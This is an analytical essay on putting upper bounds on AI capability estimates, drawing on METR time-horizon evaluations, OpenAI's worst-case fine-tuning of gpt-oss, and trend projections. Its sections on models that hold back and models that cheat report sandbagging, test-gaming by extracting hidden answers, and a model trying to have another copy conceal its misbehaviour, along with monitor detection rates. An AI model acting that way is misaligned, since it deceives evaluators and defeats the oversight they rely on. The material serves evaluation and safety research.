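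Some attackers can use their budget for repeated attempts instead. If a model succeeds with probability $p$ on each attempt and the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success in $k$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^k$. A model that succeeds 1% of the time therefore has a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts. The single-attempt score greatly understates what an attacker can achieve with the model if they can recognise a success and lose nothing by failing. The advantage is smaller if the target can notice failed attempts.

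Evaluators can also add a safety margin by assuming that a model is more capable than it looked by a fixed amount. The margin has to cover whatever later elicitation could add, which nobody knows in advance. GPT-4 Turbo's score in the buffer overflow tests rose fourteenfold, so a margin that only doubled its original score would have been too small. Barnett and Thiergart report that the first versions of Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's safety policies explicitly relied on a related "safety buffer", a gap between warning signs and the dangerous capability itself. They consider this buffer poorly supported, because the capability could appear sooner after the warning signs than expected, or at the same time.

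A margin in hours also protects more at some task lengths than at others. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks get barely harder for AI as their length rises from 2 to 30 minutes. Outside that range, difficulty rises fairly steadily with the logarithm of the length. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A margin of "twice the measured horizon" would protect very little at 5 minutes and considerably more at 5 hours.

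### Training a model to be dangerous

A developer can try to find an upper bound by making its own model as dangerous as possible, instead of guessing a margin. OpenAI did this before releasing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. Anyone can download that model's weights and retrain it, so testing only the released version would have shown little about what an attacker could do with it.

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) took the role of an attacker who has machine learning expertise, data on harmful skills and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but who can't build such a model from scratch. They fine-tuned the model, which means training it further for a particular purpose. They first rewarded it for complying with dangerous requests until it almost never refused. For biology, they then trained it to browse the web and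 answer specialist questions, and for hacking they trained it on security puzzles.

The released model's refusals had hidden much of what it could do. It scored zero on a set of written questions about creating biological threats because it declined to answer them, while the fine-tuned version scored above the approximate expert baseline of 20%. But the fine-tuned model still did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. It beat OpenAI's o3 model by one point on one of the four main biology tests and did worse on the other three. The case for release rested mainly on this comparison, because OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" capability threshold. The extra training made little difference to hacking ability, and no model could complete any of the simulated network attacks without hints.

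Wallace and colleagues then checked whether more effort would have changed their conclusion. Having many copies of the model vote on the biology questions did not help. None of the additional methods they tried for hacking raised the score by more than four percentage points. They estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional-level puzzle to solve 75% of them. These results are better evidence of a ceiling than the scores alone, because they show that several kinds of extra effort yielded little.

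They do not show that every kind would. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was limited and their scaffolds were simple, so they may have underestimated the model's maximum capability. An attacker could also retrain the model on the hazardous biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out. A comparison with o4-mini, whose biology data OpenAI had not reduced in the same way, found no clear loss of biological ability from the filtering, which suggests that such retraining would not easily improve the model.

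METR (2025) reviewed the method and made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI said it had adopted nine of them. The most useful was to fine-tune the model on material more like ProtocolQA, which tests the ability to find errors in laboratory protocols. This test was especially important because o3 already exceeded the expert baselines on the other three biology tests that METR considered. OpenAI built a set of protocols with deliberate errors for the training. The model still fell short of the expert level afterward, which is much more informative than the same result without the training.

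OpenAI limited the review to suggestions it could carry out in 14 business days. It did not ask METR to consider better-funded actors, such as a biology company that retrains the model heavily and publishes the result. This upper bound therefore depends on the attacker's budget, and it has no probability attached.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) says the company's safety advisory group concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach High capability in biology, chemistry or hacking. Outsiders cannot fully check this conclusion. OpenAI told METR that it had set internal thresholds for biology and chemistry in advance, but it did not share them or the reasoning behind them. Readers can therefore see roughly where the upper bound on the model's capability lies, but not how close it is to those thresholds.

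### The checks behind 2 hours 42 minutes

METR could not fine-tune GPT-5.1-Codex-Max toward harm in its November 2025 evaluation, but it tested how much its estimate depended on its own decisions. The results show how much higher than the headline figure an estimate can be.

| How METR computed the 50% time horizon | Result |
|---|---|
| Standard scoring | 2 h 42 min |
| Without seven faulty tasks | 3 h 28 min |
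| Counting cheating as success | about 3 h 50 min |
| Both of these changes | about 5 h 15 min |
| Best result of any model on each task | about 10 h |
| The same, without the faulty tasks | 15 h 35 min |

METR found the faulty tasks by reading failed attempts. Some tasks were ambiguous, and others assumed tools the model did not have. Dropping seven of them raised the estimate by about 28% and GPT-5's by the same proportion, so the newer model's lead did not change. The procedure is biased upward, because METR looked for faults only in tasks the model had failed.

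METR used a monitor based on GPT-5 to check 385 attempts for cheating. The monitor flagged 27, and human reviewers confirmed 14. METR considered those 14 unambiguous and scored them as failures. In earlier data, the same monitor had caught 95% of the known cases, so undetected cheating probably did not inflate the score much.

Together, the two changes roughly double the headline estimate and give a 95% interval of 2 to 17.4 hours. The top of that interval exceeds METR's worst-case projection for the following April, which was 13 hours 25 minutes. METR still regarded the result as far from concerning, because it considered even 20 hours insufficient for either danger. But the comparison shows that scoring decisions can affect the estimate as much as several months of expected progress.

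The last two rows of the table show whether the tasks could have detected a much more capable model. METR gave a hypothetical model the best result that any real model had achieved on each task. It reached about 10 hours, so the tasks could distinguish GPT-5.1-Codex-Max from a far better model. This figure overstates what one model could do because it combines the luckiest results of many. It is also well short of 20 hours, so the same tasks would soon become inadequate.

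METR could not test everything from outside, so it relied on OpenAI's unverified written assurances. OpenAI stated that it had not artificially suppressed relevant capabilities or directly trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning, that it knew of no evidence contradicting METR's core results, and that it had shared any elicitation methods or internal tools known to improve performance drastically.

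The assurance about elicitation is the most valuable one for an upper bound. OpenAI's researchers would know whether they had a scaffold that would multiply the model's score, as Project Naptime's did for GPT-4 Turbo, but METR could not find this out through more testing. Even a truthful assurance covers only methods that OpenAI had found by November 2025, and the company stood to gain from a reassuring report. Its answers are still worth having, partly because it would be embarrassed if a specific claim later proved false, but the bound holds only if those answers are true.

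### Why the upper end widens

METR's February 2026 estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. The upper end is more than five times the estimate, while the lower end is a little under half of it. This asymmetry comes from the way METR fits its curve.

METR assumes that a model succeeds on a task of length $t$ with probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}},$$

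where $h$ is the 50% time horizon and $\beta$ determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. It follows that the 50% horizon is $4^{1/\beta}$ times the 80% horizon. For Claude Opus 4.6 the 80% horizon was roughly 70 minutes. If $\beta$ is 0.6, the 50% horizon is then about 12 hours, but if $\beta$ is 1, it is only 4 hours 40 minutes. Long tasks that the model fails would show how steep the curve really is. METR had few of these, and no task longer than 30 hours.

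When there are too few hard tasks, results on easy ones can have a surprisingly large effect on the estimated time horizon. In a March analysis of its modelling choices, METR (2026) altered Claude Opus 4.6's record so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although this made the record strictly better, the estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. A few odd failures on very easy tasks had flattened the fitted success curve, so it crossed 50% at a longer task length.

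The interval comes from bootstrapping. A program draws many random samples from METR's tasks and the model's attempts at them, allowing repeats, and fits a new curve to each sample. The middle 95% of the resulting horizons form the interval. Some samples contain very few of the long tasks that the model failed, so their curves fall to 50% success only far beyond the longest task in the set. The lower end of the interval varies less because the set has plenty of shorter tasks. The newsletter Understanding AI quotes METR's David Rein calling the measurement "extremely noisy."

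A handful of tasks can also shift the estimate itself. About 15% of METR's tasks are public, and without them Claude Opus 4.6's horizon drops from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most of the difference comes from a few AI research tasks where the model did very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR suspects that the drop is just noise from a small set of tasks. METR's estimates of how long tasks take people are also noisy, and correcting for that might lower the horizon by another 25 to 40%. Most of the reasonable alternatives that METR tried produced lower 50% horizons for recent models. The 66-hour figure therefore probably reflects the shortage of hard tasks more than Claude Opus 4.6's ability, although the data cannot rule out a horizon that long.

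Adding hard tasks can bring the upper end of the range closer to the best estimate. In January, METR (2026) increased the number of tasks of 8 hours or longer from 14 to 31, and the upper end for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.5, fell from 4.4 times the best estimate to 2.3 times. But METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks and estimated the length of the others. Models also improved faster than METR could add tasks, and in a February progress report METR (2026) already described the larger set as nearly saturated.

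Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview exceeded the range that METR's tasks could measure reliably. In May, METR put the time horizon of an early version at "at least 16 hours", with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, and warned that figures above 16 hours are unreliable. The Decoder reports METR's view that the tasks could still distinguish a much more capable model from the best publicly known ones, but could not support precise comparisons or extrapolations. The model's estimate is higher than Claude Opus 4.6's, but the top of its interval is lower, so ranking models by their upper ends would be misleading. "At least 16 hours" is also a lower bound, so it doesn't give planners an upper limit. METR has since added far longer tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

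### Models that hold back

Harder tasks and better scaffolds help only if the model tries to succeed. If it deliberately underperforms, for example to avoid restrictions or retraining, its score will understate what it can do.

A simple correction shows by how much. Suppose a model succeeds on 30% of attempts and may have held back on up to 40% of them. It then made an honest effort on at least 60%, and all of its successes came from those. If the attempts on which it held back were no easier or harder than the rest, its true success rate could be as high as

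$$\frac{0.30}{1 - 0.40} = 50\%.$$

That figure assumes the model held back at random. If it deliberately failed only tasks it could have done, the true rate would be 30% plus 40%, or 70%. An evaluator who doesn't know which attempts the model failed on purpose should use the higher number.

The correction needs an upper limit on how often the model held back, and there is little evidence for setting one. METR expected that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max could easily recognise METR's tasks as tests, an ability called evaluation awareness. This ability would let the model sandbag but doesn't show that it did. METR therefore examined 81 transcripts in which it could read the model's reasoning, 30 by hand and 51 with an automated monitor, and found no sign that the model had considered underperforming. The monitor flagged seven transcripts, but human reviewers judged all seven to be false alarms.

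METR had found that this monitor caught 79% of artificial examples of sandbagging. Only 31 of the transcripts came from tests of research ability. If the model had sandbagged on 12% of such runs, a monitor with that detection rate would have flagged none of them about one time in twenty. The transcripts therefore support an upper limit of about 12% on the share of runs the model sandbagged. With a measured success rate of 30%, the true rate could be as high as 34% if the model held back at random, or 42% if it held back only on tasks it could solve.

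Even this limit is optimistic. It assumes that real sandbagging is as easy to spot as the artificial kind, that the reviewers did not dismiss a real case, and that the 31 runs are typical, although 11 came from an earlier version of the model. A model that can hide its reasoning could escape the monitor far more often than 21% of the time. METR acknowledged that its evidence was weak and that it was not sure it would find direct evidence if the model were sandbagging.

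METR gave more weight to indirect evidence. The model's result matched the trend from earlier models, what OpenAI expected from the computing power used in training, and scores on other benchmarks. METR also considered the model too unreliable to carry out sophisticated deception of evaluators without leaving traces. These arguments make a large hidden jump in ability unlikely. However, if earlier models had also held back, the trend would be too low and matching it would be weaker evidence. The argument from unreliability also weakens as models improve.

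Fine-tuning offers a more direct check. Training a model on correct answers may reveal an ability that it had been hiding. Barnett and Thiergart accept that this might work where people can supply the answers, as with known security flaws. They point out that it cannot bring out an ability to invent attacks that humans have not discovered, because nobody can supply examples of them. Fine-tuning can therefore help to bound only what a model does with known methods.

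### Models that cheat

Cheating causes the opposite problem. A passed test is a lower bound only if the model passed it fairly, because a model that finds the answer key has not shown that it can solve the task. Cheating changed the estimate for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max by about an hour. It made the estimate almost meaningless for GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) introduced in July as the company's new flagship.

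METR (2026) evaluated the model in June and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, it used its intermediate submissions to learn about hidden tests. METR then calculated the 50% time horizon in three ways.

Counting the cheating attempts as failures, as METR usually does, gave an estimate of 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval from 5 to 40. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400, the top of which is more than five years of full-time work. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, over 20 times the estimate from counting them as failures. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the same choice between failure and success had changed the result by a factor of only 1.4.

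The data cannot show what the model would have done if it had not cheated. Scoring the cheating attempts as failures assumes it could not have solved those tasks honestly, while scoring them as successes assumes it could have solved all of them. Leaving the attempts out avoids both assumptions, but it removed all the data on several of the long tasks that determine the upper end. METR did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It also noted that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so even a complete record of cheating under one set of instructions might not hold under another.

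The highest figure, 270 hours, would be a safe but useless upper bound, because METR's tasks cannot measure times that long and the number depends almost entirely on the shape of the fitted curve. The usual scoring gives a reasonable lower estimate of honest problem-solving, but it could be too low for an upper bound because it gives the model no credit for the skills it used to get around the test. Those skills could matter in a real attack on a computer system.

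METR judged that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research. It believed, based on the long-term trend and further benchmark scores shared by OpenAI, that the model was not significantly beyond the best existing models in software and research. The judgment is plausible, but it relies on OpenAI's figures and on the assumption that this model follows the trend, and METR's own test could not confirm either.

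METR took some comfort from how openly the model misbehaved. OpenAI had monitored its internal use of the model and told METR about incidents, including attempts to have another copy of the model conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR reasoned that if OpenAI could catch this, it would probably also catch more dangerous tendencies. But METR said it could become more worried if future models showed far fewer problems, because they might have learned to avoid detection. An ordinary test before release cannot distinguish such models from ones that have stopped misbehaving, and METR said that doing so would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

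## Projecting the bound to a future date

An upper bound on a current model covers the models its developer will train next only if evaluators add an assumption about growth. METR extended a bound this way for OpenAI in November 2025, using a method simple enough to check by hand.

METR first had to decide how far ahead to look. Its GPT-5 assessment covered "incremental development", defined as any improvement no larger than the step from OpenAI's o3 to GPT-5. METR later saw that this definition was circular, because it fixes in advance how much progress the assessment allows for. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR looked six months ahead instead.

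### From November 2025 to April 2026

METR resampled its data by bootstrapping, the technique it also uses for its 95% intervals. From each sample, it estimated a 50% time horizon for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and a growth rate for OpenAI's models over the past years. It then projected that time horizon forward exponentially, using the growth rate from the same sample.

METR also started every curve 60 days earlier, because developers can use a model internally before they release it, and OpenAI might already have had something better by the release date. METR then took the 97.5th percentile of all the curves at each future date, which gave 13 hours 25 minutes for April 2026.

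Each curve has the form

$$h(t) = h_0 \times 2^{(t+60)/d},$$

where $h_0$ is the new model's estimated horizon, $t$ is the number of days since its release, and $d$ is the doubling time in days. METR compared its result with two trends, a doubling every seven months (about 213 days) and a doubling every four months (about 120 days).

OpenAI released the model on 19 November 2025. By 19 April 2026, 151 days had passed, so the exponent is 211 divided by the doubling time. The horizon grows by a factor of 1.99 on the slower trend and 3.38 on the faster one. The table applies these factors to METR's best estimate of 162 minutes and to 350 minutes, the top of its 95% interval.

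| Starting horizon | Doubling time | Horizon on 19 April 2026 | Date of reaching 20 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 162 min | 213 days | 5 h 22 min | late May 2027 |
| 162 min | 120 days | 9 h 08 min | early September 2026 |
| 350 min | 213 days | 11 h 35 min | early October 2026 |
| 350 min | 120 days | 19 h 44 min | 21 April 2026 |

METR's figure of 13 hours 25 minutes lies between the last two rows. A curve that starts at 350 minutes and doubles every 176 days would give the same figure.

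Without the 60-day shift, the second row would be about 6 hours 28 minutes instead of 9 hours 8 minutes. METR chose the shift before OpenAI had told it anything on the subject. METR later received confidential information that it believed justified the final ceiling of 20 hours, but outsiders cannot check this.

Later evidence from Anthropic suggests that 60 days can be too short. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR found an unreleased model there whose training had ended in July 2026. METR's investigation ran until 29 October, at least 90 days later. A 90-day shift would raise the second row to 10 hours 52 minutes. Anthropic is a different company, and a model that has finished training may not yet be in daily use, but the lead of internal models should have its own range of values rather than a single number.

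### Why the worst values should not be stacked

The last row of the table combines a very high starting horizon with fast growth. This combination is much less likely than 2.5%, because both inputs have to be unfavourable at once. If two independent inputs each have a 2.5% chance of exceeding their upper limits, the chance that both do is 0.025², or about 1 in 1,600.

The sum can also exceed the stacked value in other ways, such as an extremely high start with average growth. A rough model can be used to estimate how likely that is. METR's 95% interval for the starting horizon, 75 to 350 minutes, is symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, because each end is a factor of 2.16, or 1.11 doublings, from the central estimate of 162 minutes. For growth, the model assumes that the slow and fast trends mark the ends of another 95% interval, which allows 0.38 doublings either way over 211 days. This assumption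 is invented. The central projection for April is then 7 hours.

Stacking adds the two margins, which gives 1.49 doublings above the centre, or 19 hours 44 minutes. If the inputs are independent and their logarithms follow a normal distribution, the correct margin for the 97.5th percentile is instead

$$\sqrt{1.11^2 + 0.38^2} \approx 1.18$$

doublings, which gives about 15 hours 50 minutes. The chance of exceeding the stacked figure is only about 0.6%. With more inputs the discrepancy grows. Someone who also stacks the worst scoring rule, the longest internal lead and the best imaginable scaffold can no longer say what probability the result carries.

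METR's bootstrap projects each sample's horizon and growth rate as a pair, so it avoids stacking their extremes and accounts for any connection between them. METR notes that errors in its estimates for different models are highly correlated, because much of the uncertainty comes from which tasks are in the set. A sample with unusually easy tasks raises the estimated horizons of old and new models together, so it may hardly change the growth rate. Stacking would be right only if the horizon and growth rate always reached their extremes in the same samples.

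In the rough model, uncertainty about the starting level stays at 1.11 doublings, while uncertainty about growth increases with time and takes about a year and a half to become as large. For a six-month bound, harder test tasks would therefore narrow the range more than a better estimate of the trend would.

### The bound as a date

Solving the formula for time gives the date on which a curve reaches a horizon $H$:

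$$t = d \log_2(H/h_0) - 60.$$

The dates in the table use 20 hours, the ceiling that most of METR's extrapolation methods stayed under. A model that reached 20 hours would be outside the range that METR's assessment covered, but it would not necessarily be dangerous.

Starting from METR's best estimate of 162 minutes, the two trends reach 20 hours almost nine months apart. Starting from 350 minutes instead brings the date forward by 133 days on the fast trend and 237 days on the slow one, because the 1.11 doublings between the two starting points take longer on the slow trend.

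Stacking also makes the projected date too early. In the rough model above, the horizon has a 1 in 40 chance of reaching 20 hours by about 5 June 2026, but the stacked date is 21 April, more than six weeks earlier. A planner who treats 21 April as the 1 in 40 date gives up preparation time that the stated probability allows. Planning for the earlier date may be worthwhile, but it should be a deliberate choice.

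### When the starting point is unclear

METR called its projection "within-model", meaning it covers only the uncertainty the chosen method can represent. Bootstrapping varies the sample of tasks but not the rules for scoring them. METR's estimate of about 5 hours 15 minutes, which counts cheating as success and drops the seven faulty tasks, would grow to 17 hours 46 minutes by April on the fast trend. This central projection under different scoring rules exceeds METR's 97.5th percentile. Starting from the top of that estimate's interval, 17.4 hours, the same trend gives about 59 hours. METR's claim that "most" methods stay below 20 hours therefore depends on its scoring.

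The problem is worse for newer models. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports METR's view that the model's upper limit of more than 20 hours was probably noise from limited data. A forecaster who started from that limit would have reached METR's ceiling on the first day. The effect is larger for Claude Opus 4.6, for which Lee cites an interval of 5 to 66 hours. The same 211 days of fast growth would raise the best estimate from 12 hours to 41 and the upper end from 66 hours to 223.

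For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, there is hardly a starting point to project from. METR (2026) found that the estimate ranges from 11.3 hours to more than 270, depending heavily on how evaluators treat the model's cheating. That range spans more than four and a half doublings, or about a year and a half of progress at one doubling every four months. A more precise growth rate cannot make up for this. Evaluators in that position can still publish a separate projection for each scoring rule, but a single bound would hide the largest source of uncertainty.

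The projection also depends on the chosen success rate. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.5 had an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, about the same as older models, while its 50% horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes, a record at the time. An evaluator who tracked only the 80% horizon would have seen almost no growth.

### Whether hours are the right thing to project

Nguyen and Fithian point out that release dates play no part in estimating METR's time horizons, so the exponential trend is purely an observation, with no theory of why horizons grow. They do not dispute the trend, but their finding that difficulty barely rises between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes raises a doubt about its pace. According to Lee, GPT-4 had a horizon of 4 minutes in March 2023 and o1 had one of 40 minutes in December 2024. Models crossed most of that range between those dates, so growth measured over the period may be too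 fast for tasks that take many hours. A projection based on it would then be too high, which is the safer error for an upper bound.

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin makes the broader objection that the benchmark provides almost no evidence on whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers or become an existential danger, because its tasks are contrived and its human completion times come from a small, biased sample of METR's peers. Most of the tasks involve no other agents, few scarce resources and little penalty for mistakes.

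These are good reasons to distrust the number of hours, but weaker reasons to distrust the growth rate. If METR's human times were all twice as long as they should be, every horizon would be twice too high, but the doubling time would not change. The projected dates would be one doubling time too early. A percentage error that grew with task length would be more serious because it would distort the growth rate.

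Some evidence suggests such an error. The longer tasks in METR's November 2026 update include some that require judgment, and models did worse on these than on coding. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff considered none of the results useful. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success, works best where a program can check the answer. Models may therefore improve much faster on checkable tasks than at choosing what to research.

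The unit of task length may also change its meaning above about 20 hours. Cotra describes a colleague's proposal to measure a task by the calendar time a large team would need. For the tasks METR had used up to then, a team would have needed about as long as one person. But a project that would take one person a year might take a team a few weeks. AI agents are cheap and patient enough to divide up work and document it far more thoroughly than people do. If that works, models could go from 20 hours to several hundred faster than the past trend suggests.

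*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* also finds faster growth. It uses METR's data to find the longest tasks on which a model is more reliable than the human testers, who also fail more often as tasks get longer. This horizon doubled every 1.9 months, against 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period. In 211 days it would grow more than twelvefold, while the 50% horizon would double. The result is sensitive because the horizon is where the model and human success curves cross, and when the curves are nearly parallel, a small change in either moves that point a long way. Still, the same data can support very different growth rates depending on how the horizon is defined, and METR's bootstrap does not vary that definition.

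### What "if trends hold" leaves out

METR's bound also assumes that no trend-break occurs. Let $q$ be the probability of a break during the period, $f$ the probability that a break carries the horizon past the bound, and $a$ the probability of exceeding the bound without a break. The overall probability is

$$P = (1-q)\,a + q f.$$

If $a$ is METR's 2.5% and, for illustration, $q$ is 10% and $f$ is 50%, this gives 7.25%, or about 1 in 14 instead of 1 in 40. With the same $f$, a $q$ of just over 5% would double METR's 2.5%.

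Trend-breaks contribute 5 of the 7.25 percentage points, so moving to a higher percentile of METR's curves helps mainly if it also reduces $f$. Bringing the overall chance back to 2.5% would require a bound high enough that fewer than a quarter of all breaks exceeded it.

The right value of $f$ depends on the kind of break. Suppose a new algorithm doubles the horizon at once. Starting from METR's best estimate, the fast trend then gives 18 hours 16 minutes in April, well over the bound, while the slow trend gives 10 hours 44 minutes. If the pace of growth instead doubles 75 days after the release, the fast and slow trends give 14 hours 10 minutes and 6 hours 52 minutes, respectively. In both cases the fast trend exceeds the bound and the slow one does not, so an even chance is not an extreme assumption. A doubled pace is also plausible, since METR later estimated a change of about that size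 at Anthropic.

METR acknowledged this weakness. It had several years of data behind the trend but had been making projections for only about eight months. It hoped to learn about developers' plans so that it could catch breaks in the trend early, and METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) lists information requested from companies among the evidence for its risk assessments. Such information could improve estimates of $q$, because a developer knows before anyone else when it is about to train a much larger model.

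### Asking experts

Past data contain no direct measurement of a break that has not happened, so forecasters need another source for $q$ and $f$. They can ask experts, who can also consider plans and research results that have not yet affected any benchmark. Judgment is often the only option for dangers without a long series of test results.

*AI and Biological Risk* gives median dates of late 2026 for AI systems that can help experts develop novel biological weapons, and early 2028 for systems that can help novices do the same. For the first date, it considers when models would be able to complete software tasks that take people 8 hours. GPT-5 had a 50% success rate on tasks that take 2 hours 17 minutes, and about two doublings would raise that length to 8 hours around April 2026. The task length for an 80% success rate was roughly a quarter as long, so it would reach 8 hours two doublings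 later, in December 2026. The paper calls this measure a very weak proxy for biological ability.

These dates are medians, so they are not upper bounds. The same forecast quotes a forecasting platform's 69% probability that the best horizon would reach 8 hours by August 2026. That gives one point of the distribution but does not determine its upper tail. Forecasters need to ask for a date with only a 1 in 40 chance of being too late, or for $q$ and $f$ separately.

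A survey of a company's own experts is not necessarily reliable, even though they know more than outsiders. By February 2026, Anthropic's models had become too capable for most of its autonomy tests. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to judge whether Claude Opus 4.6 could automate its research. The survey also covered whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools.

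METR (2026) concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. It criticised the number of respondents, the coarse questions and their framing, and cited its own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. It also objected that the company's argument overlooked how much AI could speed up research before fully automating it. Asking whether AI could replace a researcher cannot measure that speed-up.

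Sixteen people is a small sample even for measuring opinion. If all 16 members of a random sample answer no, up to 17% of the staff could still hold the opposite view at 95% confidence, since 0.83¹⁶ ≈ 0.05. Unanimous employees can also all be wrong for the same reason. In later informal polls at Anthropic, employees put the speed-up of their own work at up to 12 times, according to Infobae, while METR estimated that the company's progress had roughly doubled. These are different quantities, and METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, but a projection that used the employees' figure would have been far off.

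### Scaling with computing power

Another approach is to forecast what goes into AI progress. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, start from the observation that the time horizon and the computing power used for AI research have both grown at steady rates. In their model, the horizon depends on the computing power used for training, multiplied by a factor $A$ for the quality of the algorithms. Researchers improve the algorithms by running experiments, which use an amount of computing power $E$:

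$$\frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{1-\beta}E^{\lambda}.$$

The exponent $\lambda$ describes how much more experiments help, and $\beta$ how much harder new ideas become to find. Dividing by $A$ shows that the algorithms' growth rate is proportional to $E^{\lambda}/A^{\beta}$. This ratio stays constant only if its top and bottom grow equally fast, so in the long run the algorithms grow at $\lambda/\beta$ times the rate of $E$. If computing power for training and for experiments both grow at rate $g$, the horizon's growth rate is

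$$g_Y = \gamma\left(1 + \frac{\lambda}{\beta}\right) g,$$

where $\gamma$ is the percentage increase in the horizon from 1% more effective computing power. Halving the growth of computing power therefore halves the growth of the horizon.

The formula works only if $\gamma$ stays constant. To test this, Whitfill and colleagues looked at two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose versions differ in size but share training methods. On logarithmic scales, the horizon rose with computing power in a nearly straight line over about four orders of magnitude, with some levelling off at the top. They do not consider this evidence decisive, partly because it covers only two families.

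In OpenAI's own spending projections, the growth of computing power slows from about 2028. Applying the formula to these projections moves the date at which models would succeed half the time at one-month tasks from 2029 to 2033. At an 80% success rate, the delay would be seven years. Simple trend extrapolation may therefore give dates that are much too early for distant milestones.

A slowdown in 2028 makes no difference to a six-month bound. Over six months, the method is more useful for estimating the effect of a large increase in computing power, which is one kind of trend-break. If a developer's computing power grew twice as fast, a 213-day doubling time would shrink to about 107 days, and the projection from 162 minutes would rise from 5 hours 22 minutes to 10 hours 40 minutes. The effect would actually come later, because the model leaves out the time needed to train and release a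 system.

The method fails if AI begins to speed up research. Whitfill and colleagues assume that computing power, not labour, limits progress on algorithms, and they acknowledge that this rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems improve their own software ever faster without more hardware. They also sketch a version that includes labour. Suppose, with invented values, that labour and experiments contribute equally to research, that $\lambda/\beta$ is 1, and that effective labour initially grows as fast as computing power. If AI assistance then triples the growth rate of effective labour, the horizon's growth rate rises by half, with no change in hardware.

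The cause of the speed-up at Anthropic is disputed. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it and attributed most of it to AI. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that increased spending and other inputs appear to explain much of it. If METR is right, a bound derived from computing power alone would have been too low.

### Converting a capability index

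Forecasters can also project a broader score and convert it into hours. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one number, so it still works when METR's tasks become too easy. Naam describes a rule of thumb that a rise of about five points on the index corresponds to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. If the index rose by 15 points a year, the horizon would double every four months. Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's version of the index to estimate that the most powerful models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours.

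The conversion adds error because forecasters derived the rule from models that METR could still measure and now apply it to models that METR cannot. Naam's main complaint, however, is about realism. He calculates that at 80% success, AI handles internal research tasks of about nine minutes at Google and, after his adjustments, 16 minutes at OpenAI. Horizons converted from the index are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so at one doubling every four months, performance on real work would lag the benchmark by about 20 months if the gap stayed constant. Naam finds that the gap is growing, which would make the lag longer. His criticism rules out reading a date for automated research directly off the index, though a bound on benchmark performance can still hold.

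### Scenario models

Scenario models describe how a trend might break. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario from the AI Futures Project, describes AI systems that speed up AI research, producing better systems that speed it up further. Such a model includes a mechanism that a straight line on a logarithmic chart lacks, and an evaluator can use it to estimate how far a break would extend the horizon.

In a simple version of this feedback, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first takes 120 days, the next ones take 108, 97 and so on, and infinitely many doublings fit into 1,200 days. This makes little difference over METR's short period. Starting from 162 minutes, with the 60-day shift, the horizon would reach 9 hours 38 minutes in April 2026, compared with 9 hours 8 minutes under steady growth. After one year it would be about 48 hours instead of 31. After three years, steady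 growth gives about 2,100 hours, roughly a year of full-time work, while the accelerating version gives about three million years. By then the accelerating figure is meaningless, and a slightly different assumption about the 10% would change it enormously.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, finds that if the speed-up at Anthropic compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. The projection depends on that assumption. Infobae reports that METR saw no major obstacle in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop progress over the following 12 months. But METR had little confidence in this conclusion, and its understanding of the possible obstacles changed several times during the investigation.

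According to Naam, one projection in *AI 2027* was that by late 2026 AI would complete tasks several months long, more than 100 times the length of the real research tasks he measured. This gap counts against using the scenario's timeline as a central estimate. It does not refute the scenario as a possibility, because *AI 2027* was explicitly about fast progress and warned that benchmark tasks and real work might differ.

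Setting a bound requires probabilities, which scenarios usually don't include. Bengio and colleagues consider it plausible that progress up to 2030 slows or stops, continues at its present rate, or accelerates dramatically. A forecaster still has to estimate how likely dramatic acceleration is. The disagreement about feedback has little effect on a five-month projection but dominates a three-year one. METR's short projection avoids most of this disagreement, but gives planners only a few months of warning.

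## Comparing the bound with a danger threshold

A projected bound is reassuring only if it stays below the level at which a model becomes dangerous, and nobody knows exactly where that level is. METR judged that its 20-hour ceiling was below what either of the two dangers it considered would require, but it did not estimate by how much. Evaluators have no series of past disasters to derive a threshold from, so they set it by judgment, which adds its own error.

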